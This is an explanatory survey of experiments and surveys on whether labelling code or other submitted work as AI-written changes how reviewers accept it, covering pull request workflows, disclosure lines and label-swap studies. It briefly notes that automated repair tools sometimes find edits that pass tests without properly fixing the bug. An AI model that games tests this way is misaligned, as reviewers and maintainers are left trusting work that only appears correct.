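# Whether disclosed AI authorship biases the acceptance of contributed work

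## How contributed work is accepted and how AI authorship becomes visible

Contributed work is work that one person or program submits and someone else must accept or reject, such as a software change, a paper sent to a journal, a report of a security flaw, or a job done for a client. AI systems now produce a growing share of it, sometimes as a person's tool and sometimes almost alone, and the people who judge it often know or suspect this. Researchers in several fields have asked whether that knowledge changes the decision when the work itself is the same. Much of their evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and where reviewers leave a public record.

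### From submission to decision

A proposed change to a software project usually arrives as a pull request. On GitHub, the most common platform for such projects, a programmer with no standing in a public project can copy its code and edit the copy without anyone's permission. Each saved edit is a commit, with a short message describing it. The programmer then opens a pull request. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists what reviewers see: a description, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which compares the old code with the new. The programmer can choose when review starts by first opening the request as a draft. Nobody can merge a draft, and GitHub does not automatically ask reviewers to look at it.

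Automated tests usually come first. The project's scripts build the software with the change and run the test suite, a routine known as continuous integration, or CI. The maintainers chose the tests and how much they count in advance, but no person makes a decision at this stage. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, some projects disable the merge button until the required tests pass and at least one collaborator has approved.

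A reviewer then reads the diff and either comments, approves, or requests changes. The contributor revises, the tests run again, and this can repeat several times. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a request for changes is only advice unless the maintainers have configured it to block the merge. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, but owners and administrators can merge without any approval, so they make the final decision.

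A pull request is either merged by a maintainer, closed unmerged, or left unanswered. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, and they cite earlier repository research in which many AI-generated pull requests never got a review. Of their own respondents, 13.4% said they now review AI-authored pull requests last, and 64.9% said they put off or skip those with vague, generic descriptions. An AI label can therefore affect how a pull request is treated before anyone reads the code, and a study that counts only merged and closed requests will miss that effect.

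Pull requests from coding agents go through extra steps. Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, starts work only when someone with write access to the project asks it to, or has set up an automation that does. It opens a draft pull request, which a person has to mark ready, review and merge. By default, the project's automated workflows do not run until someone with write access has looked at the code and allowed them to, and the person who requested the work cannot approve the pull request. GitHub presents these rules as protection against bad code, but requiring write access also means that somebody inside the project already wanted the work. An outside programmer who submits a bug fix has nobody inside the project who asked for it, so a difference in acceptance between the two is weak evidence of whether labeling work as AI-written affects its acceptance.

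Acceptance by outsiders is an appealing way to measure what AI can do. Many coding benchmarks score a patch by running tests on it, but a patch can pass those tests and still be something no maintainer would want, because it is sprawling, unexplained or ignores the project's conventions. Acceptance is instead decided by a maintainer, who has to live with the consequences of merging a bad patch. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes PRArena, a website that already tracks the merge rates of several agents. These rates are sensitive to whether drafts are counted. On 20 October 2025, the rate was 86.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 63.2% for Copilot, but leaving out drafts raised Copilot's to 93.1%, because Copilot tends to polish its work in public and Codex in private.

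### How reviewers learn of AI involvement

The clearest sign of AI authorship is the account. Some agents, such as Copilot and cursoragent, commit under their own names, which reviewers see at the top of the page. Others work through a person's account but leave a trace in the branch name (Codex starts its branch names with "codex/") or add a label to the pull request.

AI authorship can also be disclosed in a trailer, a line in fixed format at the end of a commit message. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds "Co-Authored-By: Claude" by default, and *Claude Code settings* lists an option to turn the line off. Robbes and colleagues also found instruction files in which developers tell their agent never to sign a commit. Linux kernel developers use "Assisted-by" instead. Until July 2026, that line had to name the tool and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*,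 shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no useful information.

Contributors can also disclose AI use in the description of their contribution. The maintainers of Ghostty, a project examined in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), want to know which tool the contributor used and how much the work relied on it. Nearly half of the project AI policies examined in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) require some disclosure, but *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that recorded disclosure is rare even where projects ask for it.

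None of these signs proves authorship. Anyone can type a co-author line, so *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats every such mark as a declaration rather than verified authorship. The line can also disappear when a maintainer squashes several commits into one, and it can be false. It's FOSS reported that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code added a Copilot co-author line to commits even when Copilot was not in use, until its developers reversed the change.

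When a contribution isn't marked as AI-written or human-written, reviewers guess. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent signature in its commits. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, in a comment that more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor replied that AI had only done autocompletion, and the record does not show who was right.

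Horikawa and colleagues also tested how well such guessing can work by removing the signatures from commits in 1,226 projects and training detectors to find the agents' work. The best detectors ranked agent commits above human ones fairly well (an AUC of 0.859, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But agents had written only about 6% of the commits, and at that rate no more than a third of the commits a detector flagged had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, so the true share could be somewhat higher. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and much less on the code. The typical Claude Code message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people.

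Reviewers have more evidence than AI detectors because they can ask contributors questions and see how they answer. Still, the work of a careful person who writes long commit messages looks a little like AI work. Reviewers may treat unlabelled work as AI work, which blurs any comparison between disclosed and undisclosed submissions.

### AI-assisted and agent-authored work

AI authorship can mean either AI-assisted work, where a person used AI as a tool and is responsible for the result, or agent-authored work, where an AI agent produced most of it on its own, regardless of who submitted it. Copilot cloud agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who requested the work as co-author, while Claude Code's usually list the person as author and Claude as co-author. However, the order of names is only weak evidence of which kind of work a commit contains. The same co-author line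 can appear whether the AI generated one function or a whole feature, and Robbes and colleagues point out that a finished commit rarely shows how closely anyone supervised the work.

Some projects' rules distinguish between people who use AI and AI agents that act on their own. The maintainers of uv, a Python tool, accept AI-assisted code but do not allow autonomous agents. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to legally certify their submissions, and makes the human submitter responsible for the entire submission.

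In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known human would maintain AI-authored code before they would begin a review. Asked how their communication changes, about a quarter of those who gave a substantive answer reported little difference, or even an efficient exchange, when a trusted person stood behind the output. If reviewers penalize agent-authored pull requests, it may therefore be largely because the code has no owner. An experiment in which reviewers are told "the author used Copilot" is weak evidence of how they would treat a pull request from an agent's account, and vice versa. The survey falls somewhere between these two cases, because it defined AI-authored pull requests as those a reviewer perceives as substantially AI-produced, with any amount of human supervision.

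### Label effect, quality gap and selection

The label effect is the change in the chance of acceptance that the AI label alone causes. For a given piece of work:

label effect = P(accept | AI label) − P(accept | no AI label)

If reviewers would accept a patch 50% of the time without an AI-authorship label and 42% of the time with one, the label effect is −8 percentage points. No reviewer can judge the same patch afresh both ways, so experimenters randomly assign each reviewer the labelled or unlabelled version and compare the acceptance rates.

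Some experiments compare the AI label with a human label instead of with no label, which can produce a larger measured effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages by humans and by AI. They picked the AI's version 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% of the time when the experimenters swapped the labels, a difference of 13.7 points with the text unchanged. Because the swap changed both labels at once, this difference combines any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human label.

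A quality gap is a real difference in merit. If an agent's patches more often break on unusual inputs, reviewers will reject more of them even without knowing who wrote them. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on short fiction, notes that many studies of an "AI penalty" compare different human and AI works, so a lower rating could come from the readers' beliefs or from the works themselves.

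Selection effects depend on who discloses, on which work and to which projects. Suppose newcomers fill in the disclosure box while long-standing contributors skip it. Disclosed work will then have a lower acceptance rate, even if AI code is just as good and no reviewer minds it, because newcomers' work is rejected more often anyway. A raw gap in acceptance between disclosed and undisclosed pull requests can therefore combine selection effects, differences in code quality and reviewer bias.

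### Whether a label effect is bias

A reviewer who judges the same work differently when it is labeled as AI-produced is not necessarily biased. Reviewers see only signs of quality, and if AI-produced patches do fail more often, the label is one of those signs. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging an individual case partly by beliefs about its group. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, where the evaluator marks down work whose quality is plain. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds a case that most studies of discrimination had overlooked, in which the evaluator relies on incorrect beliefs about the group.

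Their model is about hiring, but it carries over to code review easily. A reviewer wants to accept work whose quality is at least *u*. The reviewer believes that work from a given group averages *μ*, and sees a noisy signal of the quality of this particular piece. Let *τ* stand for how tightly the reviewer thinks the group clusters around its average, and *η* for how precise the signal is. The reviewer then accepts if the signal reaches

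*s\** = *u* + (*τ*/*η*)(*u* − *μ*)

which is their hiring rule, slightly rearranged. Put the bar at 5 and let the reviewer believe that human patches average 5 and AI patches 3. If *τ* and *η* are equal, a human patch must look like a 5 and an AI patch like a 7. If the reviewer runs the code and studies the tests, so that the signal becomes four times as precise, the AI patch needs only a 5.5. With perfect information the difference disappears. A reviewer with a distaste for AI work sets a higher *u* for it, and no amount of evidence about the patch removes that.

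One way to tell prejudice from beliefs about quality is to give reviewers more evidence of the same kind about the work and see whether the label effect shrinks. Bohren and colleagues propose two more: ask evaluators what they believe about each group and compare the answers with the facts, or tell them the facts and see whether their decisions change. They tried both in a hiring experiment, in which "employers" offered American workers lower wages than Indian workers for answering questions, although the Americans had done no worse. The employers believed that the Americans had done much worse, and they adjusted their offers when the researchers gave them the true averages. Without this evidence, the wage gap would usually be read as prejudice. An experiment that only switches the label measures the size of such an effect but cannot identify its source.

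Some label effects are taste-based in the economists' sense but are not mistakes. Hora and Robbes report that the maintainers of Mastodon, a social network, discourage AI-assisted contributions because they value "genuine human interaction" in their work. These maintainers are openly stating a higher *u*. One can disagree with that preference, but better information about AI code would not refute it.

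Reviewers' own reports partly fit the belief account. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept a change that had passed CI without asking for more explanation. For refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, the share answering "likely" or "very likely" fell from 52.3% for human-authored changes to 19.7% for AI-authored ones. This was the largest drop among the eight kinds of change in the survey, and tests can easily miss a hidden side effect of refactoring. But the share also fell for low-risk cleanup, from 86.2% to 73.6%, where it is harder to say what reviewers feared. The AI question always came second and asked about additional *human* explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone.

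## Experiments that change only the author label on code

Only a few experiments have randomly assigned author labels to identical code, and their results seem to conflict. Some researchers found a penalty for the AI label, and others found none. The conflict arises partly because reviewers were given different tasks. Some experiments had them accept or reject the code, while others had them rate the code or its supposed author.

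### Machine labels before language models

The earliest of these experiments predate AI coding assistants. In 2020, "machine-written" code usually meant the output of an automated repair tool, which edits a faulty program until it passes its tests. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 computer science students reviewed 60 pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. The pull requests came from open-source projects, and people had written all of them. They averaged only 2.7 changed lines because they had to fit on the scanner's screen.

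Before each pull request, the students spent five seconds looking at a picture of its supposed author, which was a man, a woman or a computer avatar. They then had 25 seconds to read the change and press a button to accept or reject it. The researchers prepared two versions of the materials and paired each pull request with a different picture in each, so they could compare how different students treated the same change without showing it to anyone twice. They told the students that the study was about how programmers make decisions in code review, and did not mention that authorship mattered.

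The students accepted 78.0% of the changes with the machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's photograph and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues report a 4% penalty for machines, which matches the gap between the machine label and the average of the two human labels. The gap between the machine label and men alone was only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 570 reviews per label. The researchers ran one statistical test across all three labels (p < 0.05), which shows only that the rates differed somewhere. The largest difference was between women and the other two labels, so much of the apparent penalty for machines comes from the higher acceptance rate for women.

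The students accepted changes labelled as machine-generated almost as often as those labelled as men's, but their comments were much more negative. When the researchers asked them afterwards to compare machine-generated and human-generated changes, they made 23 remarks that the machine's were worse and 8 that they were better. One student called the machine's code "more confusing and harder to read", although a person had written it. Asking for a comparison may have prompted some of these remarks.

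*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller experiment by some of the same researchers, with a result in the opposite direction. Ten students reviewed six patches to a Java charting library. The bug report for each patch named its author as either the repair tool jGenProg or a programmer called David Gilbert. The students were 8% less likely to accept patches with the human name, but with so few reviews the difference could easily be chance. They rated the human-labelled patches higher for readability and style, but the machine-labelled ones higher for overall quality.

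A human label can also reduce trust in code that does not look like something a person would write. *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues in which a repair tool called GenProg had made every repair. Programmers who believed that a person had made the repairs lost trust in that person after seeing them, while those who knew about GenProg trusted it as much as before. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that GenProg's edits, which work but look odd, fell short of what the programmers expected from a human. Their own experiment used real repairs by both humans and GenProg, and 51 programmers trusted the human ones more. Because the code differed along with the label, this result does not separate the label's effect from that of any difference in quality.

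### Rating an engineer who used AI

The main evidence of a penalty since the arrival of language models comes from a large Chinese technology company. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, describe an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same snippet of Python, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI assistance. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower.

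Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, gives figures from the full paper, *Competence penalty is a barrier to the adoption of new technology*, by Gai, Hou and Tu. The researchers registered their plan in advance and varied both the author's gender and the use of AI. The average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when the author was said to have used AI. This is a drop of 0.31 standard deviations (d = −0.31), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

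The reviewers marked down the engineer, but their ratings of the code barely changed. The average code ratings with and without AI were 7.02 and 6.90, not necessarily in that order, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.265). The true difference could be as large as a third of a point but is unlikely to be much larger. Since reviewers of a pull request are supposed to judge the code, the 9% figure is poor evidence that disclosing AI use makes a pull request less likely to be merged.

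It can also be reasonable to think less of the engineer without thinking less of the code, because a good snippet is weaker evidence of a programmer's skill if an AI tool may have written most of it. Judging the engineer this way would be statistical discrimination. The reviewers did reason along these lines. Among AI-assisted engineers, they credited men with 40% of the contribution and women with 35%.

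That explanation is incomplete. AI use lowered women's competence ratings by 0.83 points and men's by 0.41, and the gender difference in ratings remained after the researchers accounted for how much of the work reviewers credited to the engineer. Reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves lowered their ratings by 0.90 points for AI use, while the ratings of those who had adopted it did not change significantly. Male non-adopters lowered their ratings of women who had used AI by 1.79 points, but this figure comes from a small part of the sample, so its exact size is uncertain.

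### Accepting or rejecting a suggested revision

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, rather than give a rating. A revision here is a small edit that someone suggests in reply to a reviewer's comment, and platforms such as GitHub let others accept it with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label attributed the revision to a person or to AI.

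They also controlled whether the revision was correct, which makes the results easier to interpret than an ordinary acceptance rate. A reviewer who accepts a wrong revision is too trusting, and one who rejects a correct revision is too strict. If an AI label makes people read more carefully, they should reject more of the wrong revisions and keep accepting the correct ones, so the acceptance rate would fall because the reviewing had improved. If people simply dislike AI, they should reject more correct revisions as well.

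Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label on either kind of mistake. Reviewers did accept wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers had suspected that people struggling with difficult code would rely on shortcuts, and that the label might influence how they did so, but they found no sign that the label strengthened or weakened the effect of complexity.

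Accepting a one-click revision is a smaller commitment than merging a whole pull request from a stranger. The revision answers a reviewer's comment asking for a change at that spot. A label might matter more when the reviewer must also decide whether the project wants the change.

### AI use and seniority at Microsoft

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) looked for the competence penalty at Microsoft, where almost everyone uses AI. Between 13 October and 10 November 2025, 447 software engineers there reviewed four snippets each, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three snippets came from earlier studies of code review and contained two or four deliberate bugs. The fourth was an AI-written tic-tac-toe program with no planted bugs.

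Each snippet had a fictional author with a gender-neutral picture and one of two job titles, Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer. The commit message described the change and ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." Every reviewer saw all four combinations of title and closing sentence, randomly matched to the snippets. The reviewers could comment on individual lines. They then rated the code's quality, readability and security, the author's competence and laziness, and how likely they would be to recommend the author for a software engineering job at their company. They were not asked whether they would merge the code.

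The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any of these measures. The estimate for competence was d = −0.07 (p = 0.481), and the experiment had a greater than 99% chance of detecting a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues reported. When Butler and colleagues left out the tic-tac-toe program, ratings of the code were about 0.02 standard deviations higher with the AI sentence (p = 0.734).

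The author's job title did affect ratings. Reviewers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when told a Level 1 engineer had written it, and rated that engineer's competence about 0.18 standard deviations lower. They considered the junior engineer's code worse in quality, harder to read and less secure. They also thought the junior engineer was more likely to give up easily, though the overall laziness score did not differ significantly. Junior and senior reviewers penalized junior authors to a similar degree, which counts against the idea that senior engineers were favouring their own group.

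However, the junior title did not significantly change how many comments reviewers left or whether they would recommend the author for a job. Reviewers may have judged a junior candidate by what a junior job requires. People can rate the same code lower because of its author and still make much the same decision, so a study that measures only ratings could overstate how much a label changes outcomes.

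Butler and colleagues also used the result to estimate how much of a real-world gap comes from bias. An earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google had found that senior engineers faced about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones. Some of that gap could reflect better code, but the Google records alone are not enough to tell. After converting both results to a common scale, they estimate that bias against identical code could account for about a third of the gap. They present this as an order-of-magnitude figure because pushback at Google and ratings at Microsoft measure different things. A similar estimate for AI would need both a clear effect in a label experiment and a corresponding gap in real submissions.

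### Explanations for the disagreement

The experiments differ in whom the label named as the author and in what the reviewers judged.

| Experiment | Supposed author | What reviewers judged | Effect of the machine or AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A machine | Accept or reject | 1.7 points lower than for men, 6.3 lower than for women |
| Bertram and colleagues | A repair tool | Accept or reject | No significant difference |
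| Acar and colleagues | An engineer using AI | Competence and work quality | Competence d = −0.31; no significant change in quality |
| Singh and colleagues | AI | Accept or reject a revision | No supported effect |
| Butler and colleagues | An engineer using AI | Code, competence, laziness and hiring | None detected; competence d = −0.07 |

Butler and colleagues think the penalty disappears as reviewers become used to AI. At the Chinese company, only 41% of engineers had tried the AI assistant after a year, while 97.8% of the Microsoft reviewers generated code with AI and over half did so often or always. The penalty at the Chinese company was −0.46 standard deviations among non-adopters and −0.02 among adopters. If those two figures held at Microsoft, the overall effect there would be about −0.03. The observed effect of −0.07 is statistically indistinguishable from that.

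This fits well, but it doesn't show that using AI *causes* people to drop the penalty. Engineers choose whether to use AI, and those who think less of AI users may be less willing to use it themselves. Çıtak describes a companion survey of 919 engineers that makes this plausible. Among those who expected little penalty from their managers for using AI, 61% had adopted it, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. The survey covered engineers' fear of other people's opinions, not their own opinions of AI users, but the two probably go together in a workplace where AI use is looked down on. None of these experiments gave AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users and tested both halves later, which would separate cause from selection.

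The Microsoft results don't settle whether the penalty will fade, either. Only about ten of the 447 reviewers never generated code with AI, too few to compare with the rest. Microsoft also differs from the Chinese company in many ways besides its use of AI, such as its workplace culture and its business selling AI coding tools. Evidence from outside software gives less reason to expect the penalty to fade. As Butler and colleagues note, Schilke and Reimann found in their experiments on trust that the penalty for disclosing AI use was smaller among people who favour technology, but still present.

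Another proposed explanation, which fits these results poorly, is that reviewers object to a machine working alone but not to a person using a tool. Butler and colleagues raise it to explain why they found no penalty when Huang and colleagues had. It is plausible because a human author can answer questions and take the blame, and many reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted a known person to stand behind AI-authored code. But the largest penalty fell on engineers who had used AI as a tool, the same arrangement that drew no penalty at Microsoft, and Singh and colleagues found no effect when they attributed the revision to AI itself. The Huang result is also weak evidence for the distinction, because code attributed to machines did about as well as code attributed to men. The distinction may still matter, since no experiment here gave the same reviewers both kinds of label.

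The difference between judging a person and judging code explains more. In all three recent experiments, the AI label had no significant effect on how reviewers treated the code. The only clear penalty was to the engineer's perceived competence. This would explain why Acar and colleagues found a penalty and Singh and colleagues did not. It cannot explain the Microsoft result, because Butler and colleagues also asked about competence, with questions adapted from earlier research on how people judge AI users. Something about the reviewers or the study design must account for that result, and familiarity with AI is the best-supported explanation.

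People may also say they distrust AI code without acting on it. The students in the brain scanner complained about machine code but accepted most of it. In a recent survey of reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests but kept the technical checks they apply to human code. If those checks mostly determine the verdict, a reviewer can start out suspicious and still reach the same decision. Suspicious reviewers may instead spend more effort, as in the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), where reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated.

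### Weaknesses of the null results

A label can only affect reviewers who notice it. Butler and colleagues never asked participants whether the author had used AI, so nobody knows how many read the label. They searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI and found them in 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled code and 7 of 236 on the rest. Some reviewers had clearly noticed the label, and others may have noticed it without mentioning it.

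On the study's own scale, the data are compatible with an average competence penalty of up to 0.13. Butler and colleagues calculate that the penalty found at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 on that scale. If every reviewer read the sentence, the data rule out a penalty that large. If fewer than about half read it, those who did could have penalized AI as heavily as the Chinese engineers did, and the average would still fall within the range.

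Job titles affected reviews at Microsoft, but reviewers may still have overlooked the AI sentence. The title was in a header next to the author's name and picture, and the header stayed on screen as reviewers scrolled. The AI sentence came at the end of the commit message, with no icon or badge. Some reviewers may have missed even the title. When the survey asked for the author's level, only 48.1% of answers matched the title on the page. Reviewers' opinions of the code's quality correlated much more strongly with their answers (0.41) than with the real titles (0.09). Butler and colleagues conclude that many people took the question as asking what level the author *seemed* to be, as one developer in a pilot had done. This is plausible, but if some reviewers did miss the title, the penalty for junior authors is also an underestimate.

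The Microsoft reviewers also had some reason to treat AI users fairly on purpose. Each saw two snippets with the AI sentence and two with its opposite, so an attentive reviewer could guess what the researchers were comparing. They also worked for a company that sells AI coding tools, were taking part in a study run largely by colleagues, and had to email their results to the study coordinator. At the Chinese company, each engineer appears to have rated only one version, which makes the purpose harder to guess. The Microsoft reviewers still favored senior authors, which is some evidence against deliberate fairness, but people may be less aware of that preference or less worried about showing it.

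Singh and colleagues' experiment avoids some of these problems because each person saw only one label, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect on decisions. If each of the 385 participants made one decision and about half saw each label, acceptance rates had to differ by at least 11 to 14 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 4-point difference as reliably, starting from an acceptance rate of about 80%, would have required roughly 1,600 people per label.

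Assuming that reviewers noticed the label, the Microsoft results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in their ratings of the code. If reviewers merge anything above a fixed standard and their ratings follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would lower the acceptance rate by three or four percentage points. Even the best null result is therefore compatible with a penalty about as large as the one that Huang and colleagues reported. A large penalty looks unlikely among reviewers who use AI every day, at least when a named colleague is responsible for the code.

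All of these experiments also leave out parts of real reviewing where a label could do more harm. Participants had to look at every piece of code they were given, whereas a maintainer can leave an AI-labelled pull request unread. They would not maintain the code they approved, so they had little reason to care whether its author would be around to fix it. The labels were pictures, names or single sentences, while a real agent's pull request may come from the agent's own account, with a long generated description and a co-author line.

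## How reviewers check work labelled as AI-produced

In the experiments on code, the AI label had little effect on whether reviewers accepted a change or how highly they rated it. The label may still lead reviewers to read for longer, run the code themselves or distrust the tests before reaching the same verdict. This extra checking takes time from other work. It also makes acceptance rates harder to interpret, because a lower rate for labelled work can come from unfair rejections or from better reviewing.

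### A stricter bar or better detection

Suppose reviewers receive 100 unlabelled patches, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a fault serious enough to reject. They merge 72 of the sound patches and 12 of the faulty ones, or 84% in total. If they had accepted only 76% of the same patches with an AI label, there would be two possible explanations.

Reviewers may have held patches labelled as AI-produced to a stricter standard. In that case, they saw the same things in the code but wanted to be surer before merging it, so they rejected patches they would otherwise have accepted with some doubt, most of which were sound. Alternatively, reviewers may have become better at finding faults, because they looked harder or knew which faults to expect. They would then have rejected more faulty patches without rejecting more sound ones.

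| | Sound patches merged (of 80) | Faulty patches merged (of 20) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 72 | 12 | 84% |
| AI label, stricter bar | 67 | 9 | 76% |
| AI label, better detection | 72 | 4 | 76% |

Under a stricter bar, reviewers reject three more faulty patches and five more sound ones. If they instead get better at detecting faults, they reject eight more faulty patches and no more sound ones. Both changes add eight rejections, so the acceptance rate alone can't show which one happened.

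Closer checking can leave the acceptance rate unchanged, because it settles doubts about sound patches as well as exposing faulty ones. If reviewers of 100 patches merged 77 sound ones and 7 faulty ones, they would accept 84%, the same as without the label, but they would reject fewer sound patches and merge fewer faulty ones.

In the hiring model of Bohren and colleagues, a stricter bar is a higher threshold, *s\**, and better detection is a more precise signal, *η*. A more precise signal brings the threshold for AI patches back towards the one for human patches, so a suspicious reviewer who checks thoroughly may treat an AI patch almost like a human one.

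Singh and colleagues knew which revisions were wrong, so they could tell whether the label made reviewers stricter or better at detecting errors. They did not find support for an effect of the label on how often reviewers accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones.

Many programmers expect suspicion to improve reviewing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, which they analysed with the help of a language model. They propose that AI code often looks so polished that reviewers become less vigilant, and that scepticism can compensate for this by making reviewers read more deeply, catch more faults and take longer. Agarwal and colleagues drew these hypotheses from practitioners' opinions and did not test them.

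### Experiments on attention and repair

The ten students in the experiment by Bertram and colleagues had up to ten minutes for each patch and could browse the whole project while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They spent an average of 348 seconds on patches with the machine label and 350 seconds on those with the human label. Their accuracy was also similar, at 65% and 60%. But they looked more at the tests when a patch had the machine label, and more at the class and method it changed when it had the human label.

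Checking the tests makes sense with a repair tool, because such tools sometimes find an edit that passes the tests without properly fixing the bug. Bertram and colleagues suggest that the students may have had this in mind. They also suggest that the students may have considered code labelled as machine-generated less readable and turned to the tests instead.

Ten students are too few to settle the question, and the main statistical result is inconsistent as reported. Bertram and colleagues report a difference in the distribution of attention with F(1, 5) = 2.149 and p < 0.05, but that F value and those degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.2, so at least one of the reported numbers is probably a misprint. A separate test of how long the students looked at the patched code was also significant.

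The best evidence for better detection comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair three small Java programs that Copilot had written from prompts chosen because they led it to make mistakes. In a zoo-management program, for example, it gave lions feathers. The researchers told a random half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin. Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants did not realise that it came from AI.

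The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the uninformed group (p = 0.042). It did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Its members also searched through the code more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload.

Knowing that AI wrote the code may have helped people interpret it, since they would have less reason to look for a hidden purpose in it. In one task, Copilot had written the expected sample answers into the program. One participant was confused by these numbers and assumed they had a special meaning.

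These results don't rule out a stricter standard for work labelled as AI-produced, though. Every routine the participants had to check contained a bug, so they could not wrongly reject a sound one. Someone who distrusted everything might also have fixed more bugs. The informed group's heavier use of Copilot may also explain some of its success. Because the label was true, it gave participants a clue about which mistakes to expect.

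*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the label was false, so it gave no such clue. The 32 participants worked in software at 20 organisations in two European countries. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, adapted from open-source code that people wrote before ChatGPT and Copilot came out. The researchers labelled each of seven segments of this code as AI-generated for some participants but not for others.

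Participants looked at the labelled segments for longer. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) for a six-line segment that took an average of 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex segment of 25 lines. It made little difference for segments that were quick to review.

One participant, a game developer, gave a possible reason for this pattern. When a person has written strangely complex code, the developer assumes there is probably a reason for it, but the same complexity in AI code just looks odd. The confusion over the sample answers in the experiment by Tang and colleagues was much the same. Reviewers seem to give unusual code the benefit of the doubt when a person wrote it, and may not when it is labelled as AI-produced.

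Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took longer without being more thorough. They base this on how far reviewers' eyes jumped from one point to the next, which was about the same with and without the label. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming. But jump length is an imperfect measure of thoroughness, because someone who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length and may notice more. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer tended to find more bugs.

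The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found. Participants also approved each file or requested changes, but the researchers analysed only the eye movements and interviews. It is therefore unclear whether the extra time helped participants find more faults, came with a stricter standard for approval, or had no effect.

The label was a highlighted block of comments that gave the name of a fictional AI tool, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews. Some checked the code against it as if it were a list of requirements, and others read it first to learn what the code was for. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from the highlighting or from comparing the code with the prompt, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have a smaller effect.

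### What reviewers report

These experiments don't cover what reviewers do when they run out of time and still have doubts. Rahman and colleagues asked about this in a survey and appear to have published the results in two papers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Both papers start from 261 responses, keep 239, and give the same breakdown by country and the same ethics approval number, so they should count as one survey rather than two that agree.

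Before inspecting the code, 52.7% of respondents had high or very high trust in human-authored pull requests, compared with 15.5% for AI-authored ones. Most respondents (64.9%) trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, while 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-authored ones more.

Respondents also considered a pull request with one part that seemed "probably not wrong" but that they could not verify in time. They chose what they would typically do if a person had written the pull request, and what they would typically do if AI had.

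| Typical action | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

This looks like a stricter standard, because the doubt is meant to be the same in both cases and only the response differs. But some respondents may have imagined a more serious doubt when they thought about AI code.

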